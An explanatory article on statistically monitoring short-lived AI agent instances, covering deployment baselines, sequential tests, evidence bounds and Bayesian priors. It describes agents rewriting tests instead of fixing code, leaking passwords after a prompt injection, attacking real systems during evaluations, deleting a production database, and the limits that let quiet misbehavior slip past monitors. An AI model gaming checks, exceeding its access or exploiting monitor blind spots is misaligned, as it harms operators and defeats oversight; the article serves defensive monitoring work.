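# Monitoring short-lived AI agent instances that never accumulate a behavioral history

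## What short-lived agent instances are and what they can be compared with

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, searching a database or sending messages to people and other agents. Many operators start a new copy of an agent for each job and delete the copy when the job ends, often within minutes or hours. Security teams usually recognize odd behavior by comparing it with a record of what the same person or machine did before. A copy that exists for forty minutes has no such record, so whoever monitors it must compare it with something else. The methods for this come largely from statistics and industrial quality control, and each catches some kinds of misbehavior and misses others.

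### How an instance starts and ends

An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, from start to end. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal for labeling AI systems, uses the word in nearly the same way, to mean one user's history of interaction with a system, such as a single ChatGPT session.

Bedrock AgentCore, the agent-hosting service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, is an example of this life cycle. According to AWS's *microVMs*, the operator first packages the agent's code and settings into a "runtime". The runtime has a lasting identity, and every change to its configuration creates a new numbered version. When a request arrives under a new session identifier, the service starts a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and files, and runs the agent inside it. The agent reads the task, then repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step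 until it has an answer. After 15 idle minutes, or after 8 hours at most, AWS shuts the microVM down and wipes its memory. A later request under the same identifier gets a new machine.

However, operators can add storage that survives the shutdown, as AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains, and an instance that starts with a predecessor's saved notes is not quite a blank copy. AWS also now offers sessions of up to fourteen days on a second type of machine, though InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes microVMs as still the default for short, bursty work.

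Single stretches of work are shorter still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because a session can contain many turns and agents have taken on longer tasks since.

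### What an instance leaves behind

An instance's log can be kept after the instance is gone. A *run* is everything one instance does in its lifetime, as recorded in its log. The monitoring framework in *AgentSpy* (2026) saves the log through a fixed sequence of steps. It starts a fresh, isolated environment, sets up the agent there, runs it, gathers the files that describe the run, and copies those files out of the environment.

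A full log holds each tool call with its inputs and results, the agent's final output, and sometimes the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Many monitors have access to only part of this. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a network gateway can collect, because prompts and reasoning are often unavailable for confidentiality reasons. Sometimes it is also unclear which instance took which action. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from customers' agents belong to the same session. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) cites a software company's security chief, who says that when AI activity lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it.

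The operator computes monitor scores from the log. A *monitor score* is a number that a rule, a statistic or another AI model gives to an action or a whole run. Higher numbers mean more suspicious behavior. For example, Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls for risk from 1 to 10. A cluster of calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and a cluster that built disguised backdoors for stealing access keys averaged 6.0. Most cases fall between these, where the operator can tell little from a raw score alone. A 4 may be routine for an agent that patches live websites but alarming for one that sends reminders. To interpret a score, the operator needs a *baseline*, which is the distribution of scores or actions to expect when nothing is wrong.

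### How behavioral monitoring normally gets its baseline

The established practice is called user and entity behavior analytics. Microsoft describes it as building a profile of typical behavior for every user and entity, then flagging departures such as an abnormally large data transfer. Microsoft's security monitoring product, Sentinel, compares each entity with its own history, its peers and the whole organization, and scores the size of any departure from 0 to 1. Learning typical behavior takes time. Sentinel's machine-learning rules typically train on 7 to 21 days of data, and Microsoft gives a range of 10 days to 6 months for the profiles of users and their peers.

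Cloud providers now apply the same method to AI agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* tells operators to establish a baseline for each agent from two to four weeks of metrics, such as how often the agent picks each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, how often it hands a case to a human and how many tasks it completes. The operator then updates the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones, although a rolling baseline can also come to treat gradually worsening behavior as normal. The right metrics depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests outbound email volume for a customer-support agent and commands executed for a coding agent.

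Microsoft's identity service, Entra, similarly determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity and flags the agent when it signs in far more often than usual or targets resources it does not usually access.

None of this can work if "agent" means a single instance. The shortest recommended learning period is two weeks, or 336 hours, and an AgentCore microVM lives for at most 8 hours, less than 2.5% of that. Switching the alarms on early doesn't solve the problem, because detectors with too little history produce false positives, as AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* warns. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, describes the same failure in Kubernetes, which runs software in disposable units called pods. A monitor that learns each pod from scratch spends most of its time in learning mode, and an attacker can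 act during that time.

Operators seem to be struggling with baselines in general. Pogorelec reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI in which nearly half of security professionals said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. The vendor has an interest in a high figure for ineffective organizations, and the figure for effective ones is based on self-assessment.

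### Attaching the baseline to the deployment

An instance has no history of its own, but its weights (the learned numbers that constitute the model), prompt and tools have usually been used in many earlier runs. A *deployment* is a combination of these that an operator starts repeatedly. *IDs for AI Systems* offers a comparison with aircraft, each of which has a tail number linking it to its incident and maintenance history. In that comparison, an instance is closer to a single flight, which has no record when it has just taken off, even though the aircraft does.

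Hirschberg proposes the matching fix for software. The operator attaches the behavioral profile to the Deployment, the lasting specification from which Kubernetes creates pods, and each new pod inherits that profile when it starts. The Deployment may have weeks or months of history even if none of its pods has lasted more than a few hours. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells a product built on this idea, but the reasoning does not depend on the product. The academic survey *SoK* (2026) likewise recommends learning baselines per deployment, from the mix of tools, their rates and arguments, and cost. The AWS advice also makes sense if "agent" means the runtime and its versions.

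The most obvious condition for inheriting a behavioral record is that the new instance must be a copy of whatever produced it. According to Hirschberg, models, prompts and tools change weekly or even daily. If AWS's two to four weeks is the right learning period, a deployment that changes every week never completes one on a single version, so the version lacks a sufficient history, just as the instance did. A high volume of runs helps, because a statistical profile depends more on the number of runs than on the number of days. After a week, a deployment that starts 500 instances a day has 3,500 runs of its current version, while one that starts five a day has 35. Version numbers can also be misleading. AgentCore creates a new version when the operator changes the configuration, but if the agent's code calls a model hosted elsewhere, an update to that model can change the agent's behavior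 without changing the version number.

When an agent's behavior shifts, Hirschberg advises checking whether a recorded change explains it, whether other kinds of behavior have stayed the same, and whether resource use is still within its usual range. The recorded change has to explain the kind of shift as well as its timing. In one of his examples, a data-analysis agent takes on a new access role two hours after a prompt revision. Prompt revisions do not normally require new access roles, so the case needs investigating.

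The tasks must also resemble the earlier ones. A coding agent that has fixed small bugs for a month will look strange on its first database migration, even when nothing is wrong. Someone must also be able to match logs to deployments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for each instance, which could carry further information about it. The most troublesome condition is that the earlier runs must have been well behaved, because a profile captures what instances usually did, whether or not they should have done it.

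### One bad instance or all of them

*Sibling instances* have the same model weights and similar prompts, tools and tasks. The *fleet* is all the instances an operator runs over a given period. Misbehavior can spread through a fleet in two different ways.

Suppose an operator runs a hundred coding agents, each told to make a failing software test pass. One of them reads a bug report containing an attacker's hidden instruction and sends a password to an outside address. This is *instance-specific misbehavior*, which arises in one or a few instances, here because of something the agent read. Now suppose all hundred agents rewrite the test because they find that easier than repairing the program. This is *shared misbehavior*, which most or all siblings show because of common weights, prompts, tasks or messages. The agent that leaks a password stands out from the other ninety-nine, but when the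 misbehavior is shared, only an agent that repaired the program would stand out.

Instances can misbehave in the same way without contacting each other. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found that every incident involved a single instance, with no attempt to coordinate with other agents. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Shared weights and a shared setup would produce such repetition, though four runs may not be most of a fleet.

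Watching each agent separately is a poor way to find such patterns. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that monitoring systems that don't correlate their data miss problems visible only across the fleet, when each agent looks normal on its own.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

For any single run, a monitor can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor stays silent |
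|---|---|---|
| **Run is well behaved** | False alarm | Correct silence |
| **Run misbehaves** | Detection | Miss |

The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that a well-behaved run gets at least one flag. *Detection power* is the chance that the monitor flags a misbehaving run or fleet in time. Lowering the score needed to raise a flag increases both.

A monitor may check a run hundreds of times, so the chance of at least one false flag per run can be much higher than the chance per check. For agent costs, AWS recommends a critical alert at 3σ (three standard deviations from the mean). If the metric follows a bell curve, a normal value strays that far about once in 370 checks. Over 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − 1/370)^200, or about 42%.

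*Detection delay* is the time from the first misbehaving action to the flag. If the delay is longer than the instance's life, the flag comes too late to stop that instance, though it may still protect against the next one. Microsoft notes that all of Entra's detections for agents are offline, so they arrive after the activity. The earliest of the Claude incidents dated to April, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, so the delay for that incident was at least twelve weeks. The evaluations in which the incidents occurred had run without Anthropic's usual monitoring for misuse.

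### Four things to compare an instance with

An operator who wants to judge a running instance has four possible comparisons, and the hundred coding agents show how they differ.

1. **The instance's own first actions.** This requires no other runs and can reveal a change partway through, such as an agent that works normally until it reads the attacker's bug report. It has little data to go on, and an agent that rewrites tests from its first step never changes.

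2. **Earlier runs of the same deployment.** This is the inherited profile. It can expose the leaked password, and also the rewritten tests if that habit began with a recent model update. If the agents have rewritten tests since the first day, the profile contains the habit as normal.

3. **Siblings running now.** The operator estimates a *pooled baseline* from the sibling instances themselves. This copes well with harmless changes that reach everyone at once, such as a slow tool that makes every agent retry. For the same reason it cannot see a hundred agents rewriting tests together.

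4. **A fixed reference.** This is a standard that does not change when the fleet's behavior changes, such as a list of permitted tools or a rule against editing test files. It can flag all hundred agents on the first day, provided that someone thought to write the rule.

Google combines several of these in a service released in private preview in 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers, in which statistical detectors flag unusual sessions, an AI model reasons about the flagged sessions, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. The service also applies a fixed standard by flagging agents that abandon their declared role or deviate from their instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives an example that a fixed standard alone could miss. A user asks an inventory agent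 to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. This may produce no error and break no explicit policy, but it stands out because sessions do not usually follow that pattern.

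## How much evidence one short run can supply

All four comparisons depend on evidence from the run itself, and a short run supplies a limited amount. Suppose the operator knows exactly how often each kind of action occurs in well-behaved and misbehaving runs. No real operator knows this, but any limit that holds under this assumption also holds for every monitor that sees the same data.

### Weighing one action at a time

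The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the run is misbehaving divided by its probability if the run is well behaved. Suppose a monitor labels every action either ordinary or suspicious. Reading a file outside the project folder might count as suspicious, although agents sometimes have good reasons to do it. If suspicious actions make up 2% of the actions in normal runs and 6% in misbehaving runs, each one has a likelihood ratio of 0.06/0.02 = 3. Each ordinary action has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, which is very slight evidence of good behavior.

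If the actions are independent of each other, the ratio for the whole run is the product of the ratios for its actions. Suppose a run of 100 actions includes 6 suspicious-looking ones, the number expected from a misbehaving run. Its ratio is 3^6 × (0.94/0.98)^94, or about 14.5. If one run in 1,000 misbehaves, the chance that this one does is still only about 1.4%.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a monitor that flags runs whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold has the highest possible detection power for its false-alarm rate.

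### Wald's sequential test

A monitor can reach a decision before the run ends. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The test is easiest to run with logarithms, because the ratios then add instead of multiplying. The total starts at zero. In the example, each suspicious-looking action adds ln 3, or 1.10, and each ordinary action subtracts 0.042. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, so that detection power is 1 − β. The monitor flags the run if the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α), declares it well behaved if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and keeps watching in between. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 90% power, the thresholds are 9.10 and −2.30. The total would reach the upper threshold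 after nine suspicious-looking actions in a row, or the lower one after 56 ordinary actions in a row.

Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same error rates. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) give a case where a fixed-length test needs about four times as many observations, when the data are normally distributed and both error rates are equally small.

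The lower threshold is awkward for monitoring agents, though, because an agent cleared after 56 actions might read an attacker's instructions at action 60. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) describes a one-sided version that never clears a run and raises a flag if the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α. The chance that a well-behaved run is ever flagged is at most α, however long the run is and however often the monitor checks. False flags therefore don't build up as they do with repeated 3σ checks.

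### The evidence bound

The average evidence per action is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of an action when the run really is misbehaving. In the example,

D = 0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.066 − 0.039 ≈ 0.027 nats.

A nat is the unit of information measured with natural logarithms. The rare suspicious-looking actions raise the total slightly more than the many ordinary ones lower it.

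A run of n independent actions supplies nD nats on average, and every monitor has to satisfy

nD ≥ (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)).

Agrawal and colleagues use a more general form, in which n is the average number of observations before the monitor stops.

The bound holds because a monitor reduces a whole log to a single yes or no. If it flags 90% of misbehaving runs and 0.01% of good ones, a flag is strong evidence of misbehavior. The right-hand side measures how much evidence the yes-or-no answer provides when the monitor flags a misbehaving run with probability 1 − β and a good one with probability α. A summary cannot distinguish the two kinds of run better than the data it summarizes, so the log must contain at least that much evidence.

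For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 90% power, the right-hand side is 0.9 × ln 9,000 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 7.96 nats. Dividing by 0.027 nats per action gives a minimum of about 300 actions. A run of 100 actions supplies only 2.67 nats, so by the same inequality, no monitor with that false-alarm rate can catch more than about 36% of misbehaving runs. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100 lowers the minimum only to about 143 actions, and large fleets cannot tolerate that many false alarms.

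The bound can also be used to check published figures. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to repeated trials of an agent, gives an example in which the agent's pass rate may have fallen from 90% to 80%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, it reports that a fixed-length test takes 109 trials and that Wald's test takes an average of 34 when the agent has got worse. An average of 34 is impossible, because D is 0.044 nats per trial and the test requires 2.38 nats, so the average must be at least 54. An average of 54 would still be about half the length of the fixed-length test.

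Real monitors detect misbehavior less often than the bound allows. With 100 actions per run, an operator who wants at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 normal runs has to set the alarm at ten suspicious-looking actions, because normal runs reach nine too often. A misbehaving run has six on average and reaches ten only about 8% of the time, while the bound allows 36%. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) gives a tighter bound of about 23% for this case.

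| Actions in the run | Highest power the evidence bound allows | Power of an alarm on the number of suspicious-looking actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 36% | 8% |
| 300 | 90% | 53% |
| 500 | no limit | 89% |

Wald's test reaches 90% power with an average of roughly 300 actions, but only if it can continue well past 300 when evidence comes in slowly. It can't continue if the instance shuts down after its 300th action.

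### How many actions agents take

Most coding sessions are much shorter than 300 actions. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls, and nine in ten had 176 or fewer. A few very long sessions raised the mean to 101, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 52 tool calls per session for Claude Code and 22 for another agent, OpenClaw.

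A session can also contain several user requests. An instance started for one job may be closer to a single request, for which Zhu and colleagues found a median of 2 tool calls and a mean of 11. So in the example, a typical run supplies less than a tenth of the evidence the monitor needs, even with perfect knowledge of both baselines.

### One decisive act

Some actions are much stronger evidence than the weak ones assumed so far. Suppose half of misbehaving runs log in with a password the operator never issued to the agent, while only one well-behaved run in a million does so, perhaps because of a clerical error. Such a login has a likelihood ratio of 500,000. Wald's upper threshold in the example is a likelihood ratio of 9,000, so one login is enough to raise the flag, even if it is the instance's first action. The bound still holds, but a single check for such a login supplies about 6.2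 nats on average, as much as 230 of the actions in the earlier example.

The monitor can justify so large a ratio without a history of the instance, because the agent has no legitimate way to get the password. A history of the deployment would not be enough by itself. If the operator has 3,500 well-behaved runs on record and none of them used an unissued password, the operator can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,170, which supports a ratio of nearly 600.

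*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 9,429 coding-agent runs based on 127 patterns of security incidents. Many of the violations are decisive, such as creating a hidden administrator account, deleting a database or hiding secrets in DNS lookups. The runs average only 12.7 steps, so a monitor could hardly catch anything by slowly accumulating weak evidence.

An alarming action is often less decisive than it looks. One tested monitor used 847 rules to search the text of the agent's actions for telltale patterns. It flagged 86% of the misbehaving runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps before the violation. The patterns also matched ordinary code, so a match had a much lower likelihood ratio than the rule's author presumably expected. AI models generated the test runs, whose logs are cleaner than real ones, so the exact percentages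 may not carry over. The operator still has to consider how often good runs trigger a rule, as well as how alarming the rule sounds.

The hard cases are therefore those in which every act is ordinary. An agent that copies a customer database one record at a time may make only the kind of query its job requires. A coding agent that weakens a test does so by editing a file, which is a routine part of its work. In these cases, the monitor again collects only fractions of a nat of evidence, unless the operator combines evidence from many runs.

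### What makes the count worse

The bound of 300 actions assumes that an agent's actions are independent, which they are not. An agent often retries a command that fails. Suppose a harmless agent has the wrong permissions and repeats one suspicious-looking command nine times. A monitor that treats the attempts as independent multiplies nine factors of 3 and gets 19,683, well over the threshold of 9,000, even though the agent made only one suspicious-looking decision and then retried the command eight times.

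An operator could keep false alarms down by raising the threshold, but would then need longer runs. If the labels on consecutive actions have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the number of suspicious-looking actions has about three times the variance it would have if the labels were independent. The required run length then rises from about 300 actions to about 900.

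The better remedy is to compute each action's likelihood ratio given everything that came before it. A retry after a failure is likely in good and bad runs alike, so its ratio is close to 1 and the retry adds almost no evidence. This requires a model of how one action leads to the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits agent logs to a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state, and checks whether the logs satisfy that assumption. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that statisticians should treat a model's behavior as a connected sequence instead of separate responses.

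Timing can also reduce the usable evidence, because only evidence from actions before the harm can help prevent it. If an agent misbehaves from the start of a 100-action run but does the damage at action 40, the bound limits the power of a timely flag to at most about 16%. If it behaves well for 60 actions and then changes, only the last 40 provide evidence of misbehavior. The first 60 lower Wald's total by about 1.1 on average, and the later evidence has to make up for that.

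In the worst case, the decisive act is also the harm. Felicia and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a startup's production database during a routine task, after actions that had looked harmless. Because an accurate alert can still come too late, as it would have after the deletion, they measure how often an alert comes within three steps of the first violation, counting only the misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The monitor with 847 rules did so in 23% of those runs, about the same as random timing.

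A monitor can avoid some of this by checking an action before it takes effect, at least when the action can't be undone. Such actions seem uncommon. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Pausing only before those would take less time than pausing before every action, but it would do less to prevent harm that builds up over many small, reversible steps.

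### What makes the count better

Since the operator usually can't make a run longer, the remaining option is to get more evidence from each action. Labeling actions only as ordinary or suspicious-looking throws much of it away. Suppose the monitor splits the suspicious-looking actions into mild and serious ones:

| | Normal runs | Misbehaving runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |
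| Mildly suspicious | 1.9% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Seriously suspicious | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

The totals are still 2% and 6%, but D rises from 0.027 to 0.051 nats and the minimum falls from about 300 actions to about 158. A continuous score can supply even more evidence per action. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of run, D is half the square of the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. If misbehavior raises the average score by one standard deviation, each action supplies 0.5 nats and the minimum is 16 actions. The operator has to measure how far misbehavior shifts a monitor's scores, and a careful agent may shift them very little.

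The monitor can also use the order of actions as evidence. Suppose good and bad runs read password files equally often and contact outside servers equally often. Counting these actions wouldn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. But if an outside connection immediately follows 1% of password file reads in good runs and 20% in bad runs, each such pair has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a bad run.

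*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes several monitors that read the sequence of tool calls. One, ChainWatch, matches the calls to six stages of a cyberattack. The paper also examines the requests that the agent's programs make to the operating system, which can reveal activity that does not appear in the tool calls. But not everyone can read whole runs. Anthropic, for example, had to rate its customers' tool calls in isolation.

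*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a test that allows for dependence between steps. Another AI model scores the run after every step. The method uses earlier runs with known outcomes to estimate how likely the whole sequence of scores so far is in failed runs compared with successful ones. It sets the threshold from the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run, so the false-alarm rate covers the entire run rather than a single check.

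They tested the method on agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems, to spot runs heading for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of the failing runs, while a simple threshold on the same scores caught 36%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because its actual false-alarm rate was 31% and the simple threshold's was 12%. Still, on every dataset they tried, it caught the largest share of failing runs among the methods that stayed within the allowed rate.

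A rate of 40% is also far higher than 1 in 10,000. Sadhuka and colleagues needed only a few hundred earlier runs in their experiments, but the number required grows quickly as the allowed rate falls. By their formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 well-behaved runs just to set the threshold.

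## Judging a new instance by the record of earlier runs

The calculations so far assumed that every well-behaved run has the same 2% rate of suspicious-looking actions, but real runs are less uniform. Tasks differ, and even repeated runs of one setup can turn out differently. In experiments reported in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others. A well-behaved instance may therefore look odd only because it is near the edge of the normal range, so the operator needs to know how wide that range is.

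A *population prior* is a probability distribution for the new instance's rate of some event, estimated from the population of earlier runs.

### Building the prior

Suppose the operator has logs from many earlier runs of a deployment and wants a prior for the rate of suspicious-looking actions.

1. For each run, count the actions and the suspicious-looking ones among them.
2. Calculate the average rate, μ.
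3. Estimate how much the underlying rate varies from run to run. This is the variance τ², and its square root τ is the standard deviation.
4. Choose the beta distribution with that average and variance. A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Its parameters follow from a + b = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1 and a = μ(a + b).

With an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, a + b is about 100 and the prior is Beta(2, 98). The parameters work like counts, so the operator treats a new instance as though it had already taken 100 actions, 2 of them suspicious-looking. Under this prior, about 4% of normal runs have an underlying rate above 5%.

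The third step is easy to get wrong because the rates in the logs vary partly by chance. In a run of 20 actions, one suspicious-looking action changes the rate by five percentage points. The observed rates in such runs would have about six times the variance of the underlying rates, so the operator has to subtract the variance due to chance. Otherwise, the prior would be worth only 16 actions instead of 100, and the monitor would accept very unusual runs as normal.

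Repeated tasks cause the opposite error by making the average success rate look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. The correct figure was 0.073, nearly three times as large, because further attempts at the same tasks provide little information about other tasks. For predicting performance on new tasks, the 400 attempts provided about as much information as 47 attempts at different tasks.

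Statisticians call the four-step procedure *empirical Bayes* because the prior comes from data instead of judgment. The procedure treats the estimated a and b as exact. A full *hierarchical model* gives a and b their own probability distributions, so the judgment of the new run also reflects uncertainty about the population. The difference matters little after thousands of varied runs, but it matters after 35, when the estimate of τ² is still very rough.

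### Five suspicious actions out of twenty

Now suppose a new instance has taken 20 actions and 5 of them look suspicious. If every normal run had a rate of exactly 2%, the chance of 5 or more would be about 0.004%. With the Beta(2, 98) prior, the chance of exactly k suspicious-looking actions out of n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k actions out of n, and B is the beta function. Adding up the terms from 5 to 20 gives about 0.045%. Ignoring the variation between runs therefore understates false alarms about twelvefold.

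| Suspicious-looking actions out of 20 | Chance with a fixed 2% rate | Chance with the Beta(2, 98) prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.71% | 1.5% | 2 |
| 4 or more | 0.060% | 0.27% | 5 |
| 5 or more | 0.0039% | 0.045% | 12 |
| 6 or more | 0.0002% | 0.007% | 36 |

The error grows toward the bottom of the table, which is where an operator with a large fleet has to set the alarm.

The prior makes a difference because the monitor updates it after every action. Before the first action, the predicted chance that it will look suspicious is 2/100. If it does, the predicted chance for the next action rises to 3/101, since this may be one of the normal runs with a higher rate. If 5 of the first 20 actions look suspicious, the updated distribution is Beta(7, 113) and the prediction is 7/120, or 5.8%. A monitor with a fixed rate still predicts 2%, so it treats each further suspicious-looking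 action as just as unlikely as the first.

For the deployment that starts 500 instances a day, an alarm at five suspicious-looking actions would produce one false alarm every four or five days, not every 52 days as it would seem. To keep false alarms below 1 in 10,000 runs, the operator has to raise the alarm level from five to six. If 30% of a misbehaving run's actions look suspicious, this change lowers the chance of catching it within 20 actions from 76% to 58%.

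These figures assume a single check after 20 actions. An operator who checks after every action can use the one-sided version of Wald's test, with predicted probabilities in place of fixed ones. The test also needs a prior for misbehaving runs. If their rates follow Beta(6, 14), which averages 30%, the 20 actions are about 357 times as probable in a misbehaving run as in a normal one. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires a ratio of 10,000, so the monitor does not raise an alarm yet. That guarantee applies to the average over all normal runs, so unusual but legitimate runs can have many more false alarms.

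*Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* (Bourazas, Kiagias and Tsiamyrtzis, 2021) develops the same approach for short industrial production runs. The chart flags measurements that are improbable given the prior and the data so far, and it updates its predictions as measurements arrive.

### Which earlier runs to include

The operator also has to decide which runs belong to the population. If it includes only runs that closely match the new instance, for example in model version, prompt, tools and type of task, there are few of them and the estimate has high variance. Including less similar runs provides more data but may bias the estimate, because their average may be wrong for the new instance.

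Suppose 2% of a deployment's 3,500 runs alter a test file. For database migrations the true rate is 4%, but only 35 of the runs were migrations. An estimate of the migration rate from those 35 runs would typically be off by 3.3 percentage points. The estimate from all 3,500 runs would be off by about 2 points, nearly all of it bias, so it is the better estimate here. The migration-only estimate becomes more accurate after about 95 migrations.

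A hierarchical model with a level for task type gives each type its own average and pulls that average toward the average for all types, most strongly for types with few runs. If the prior for task types counts as 100 runs, the 35 migrations get 35/135 of the weight, or 26%. That share rises toward 100% as more migrations are run.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed results from agents that combine a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. On nine sets of test tasks, the results ranked complete model-and-scaffold systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranked models alone with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) likewise reports that neither the coding agent nor the model predicted the score or cost of a combination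 of the two. Both works measured performance and not misbehavior, but they suggest that an operator should be reluctant to pool runs of the same model across different scaffolds.

The information in the prompt may matter even more than the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, this information had the largest effect on every task. Two deployments with the same model and tools can therefore need separate baselines if one gets detailed instructions and the other a single sentence.

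Manufacturers have a similar problem with products they rarely make. Muehlenstaedt (2018), in *Control charts in a multi product environment*, studied a plant with 147 products, most of which had fewer than ten production lots in a year. He subtracted each product's average from its measurements, divided by that product's spread, and put all the results on one chart. A flaw in a shared raw material could then show up as one pattern instead of scattered across dozens of charts. An operator could do the same with monitor scores from different types of task.

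The spread is hard to estimate from a few lots, though. In simulations of a stable process without outliers, the chart should have raised a false alarm about once in 370 lots. The actual rate ranged from once in 117 lots to once in 778, depending on how Muehlenstaedt estimated the average and spread. One measure of spread was often close to zero for products with very few lots, which made ordinary measurements look extreme.

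### Measuring the rates in production

Few operators have published how often their agents misbehave in everyday use, but Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a rate for Meta's coding agents in *Wink*. They examined hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. For each category they set up a classifier, an AI model that labels a run's log as showing the problem or not, and required at least 80% of its positive labels to be correct. They deployed the classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 runs. In a separate sample of about 42,900 runs from five weeks of use, the classifiers flagged misbehavior in 29.2%.

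| | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.9% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Endless loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Some runs fall into more than one category. Most of the behavior in these categories is ordinary failure, such as calling a tool with the wrong arguments or editing the same file again and again. Unrequested changes come closest to what a security team worries about, but that category also includes harmless edits to unrelated files. No category covers stealing data or concealing actions, so the 29% does not measure the rate of dangerous behavior.

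The classifiers also make mistakes. If 80% of their positive results were right, they would have correctly identified misbehavior in about 23% of runs, and they may have missed other cases. A baseline can still be useful despite these errors if the operator uses the same classifier for the earlier runs and the new one. The operator then mainly needs to know how often it flags normal runs, and that its errors haven't changed.

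An operator who learns a baseline from runs that a monitor corrected can underestimate how often uncorrected agents misbehave. Nanda and colleagues studied Wink, a system that sends corrections to misbehaving agents. On part of the traffic, they had it detect misbehavior without correcting it, and 18.6% of its checks found some. Where it also sent corrections, 15.1% did.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the task

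Even within one deployment, some tasks produce more failures, retries and odd commands than others, which makes it hard to compare instances fairly. Hospitals have the same problem when they compare surgeons, because the best surgeons often get the sickest patients. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) presents a solution that adjusts for each patient's risk, using data from 6,994 heart operations at a British center.

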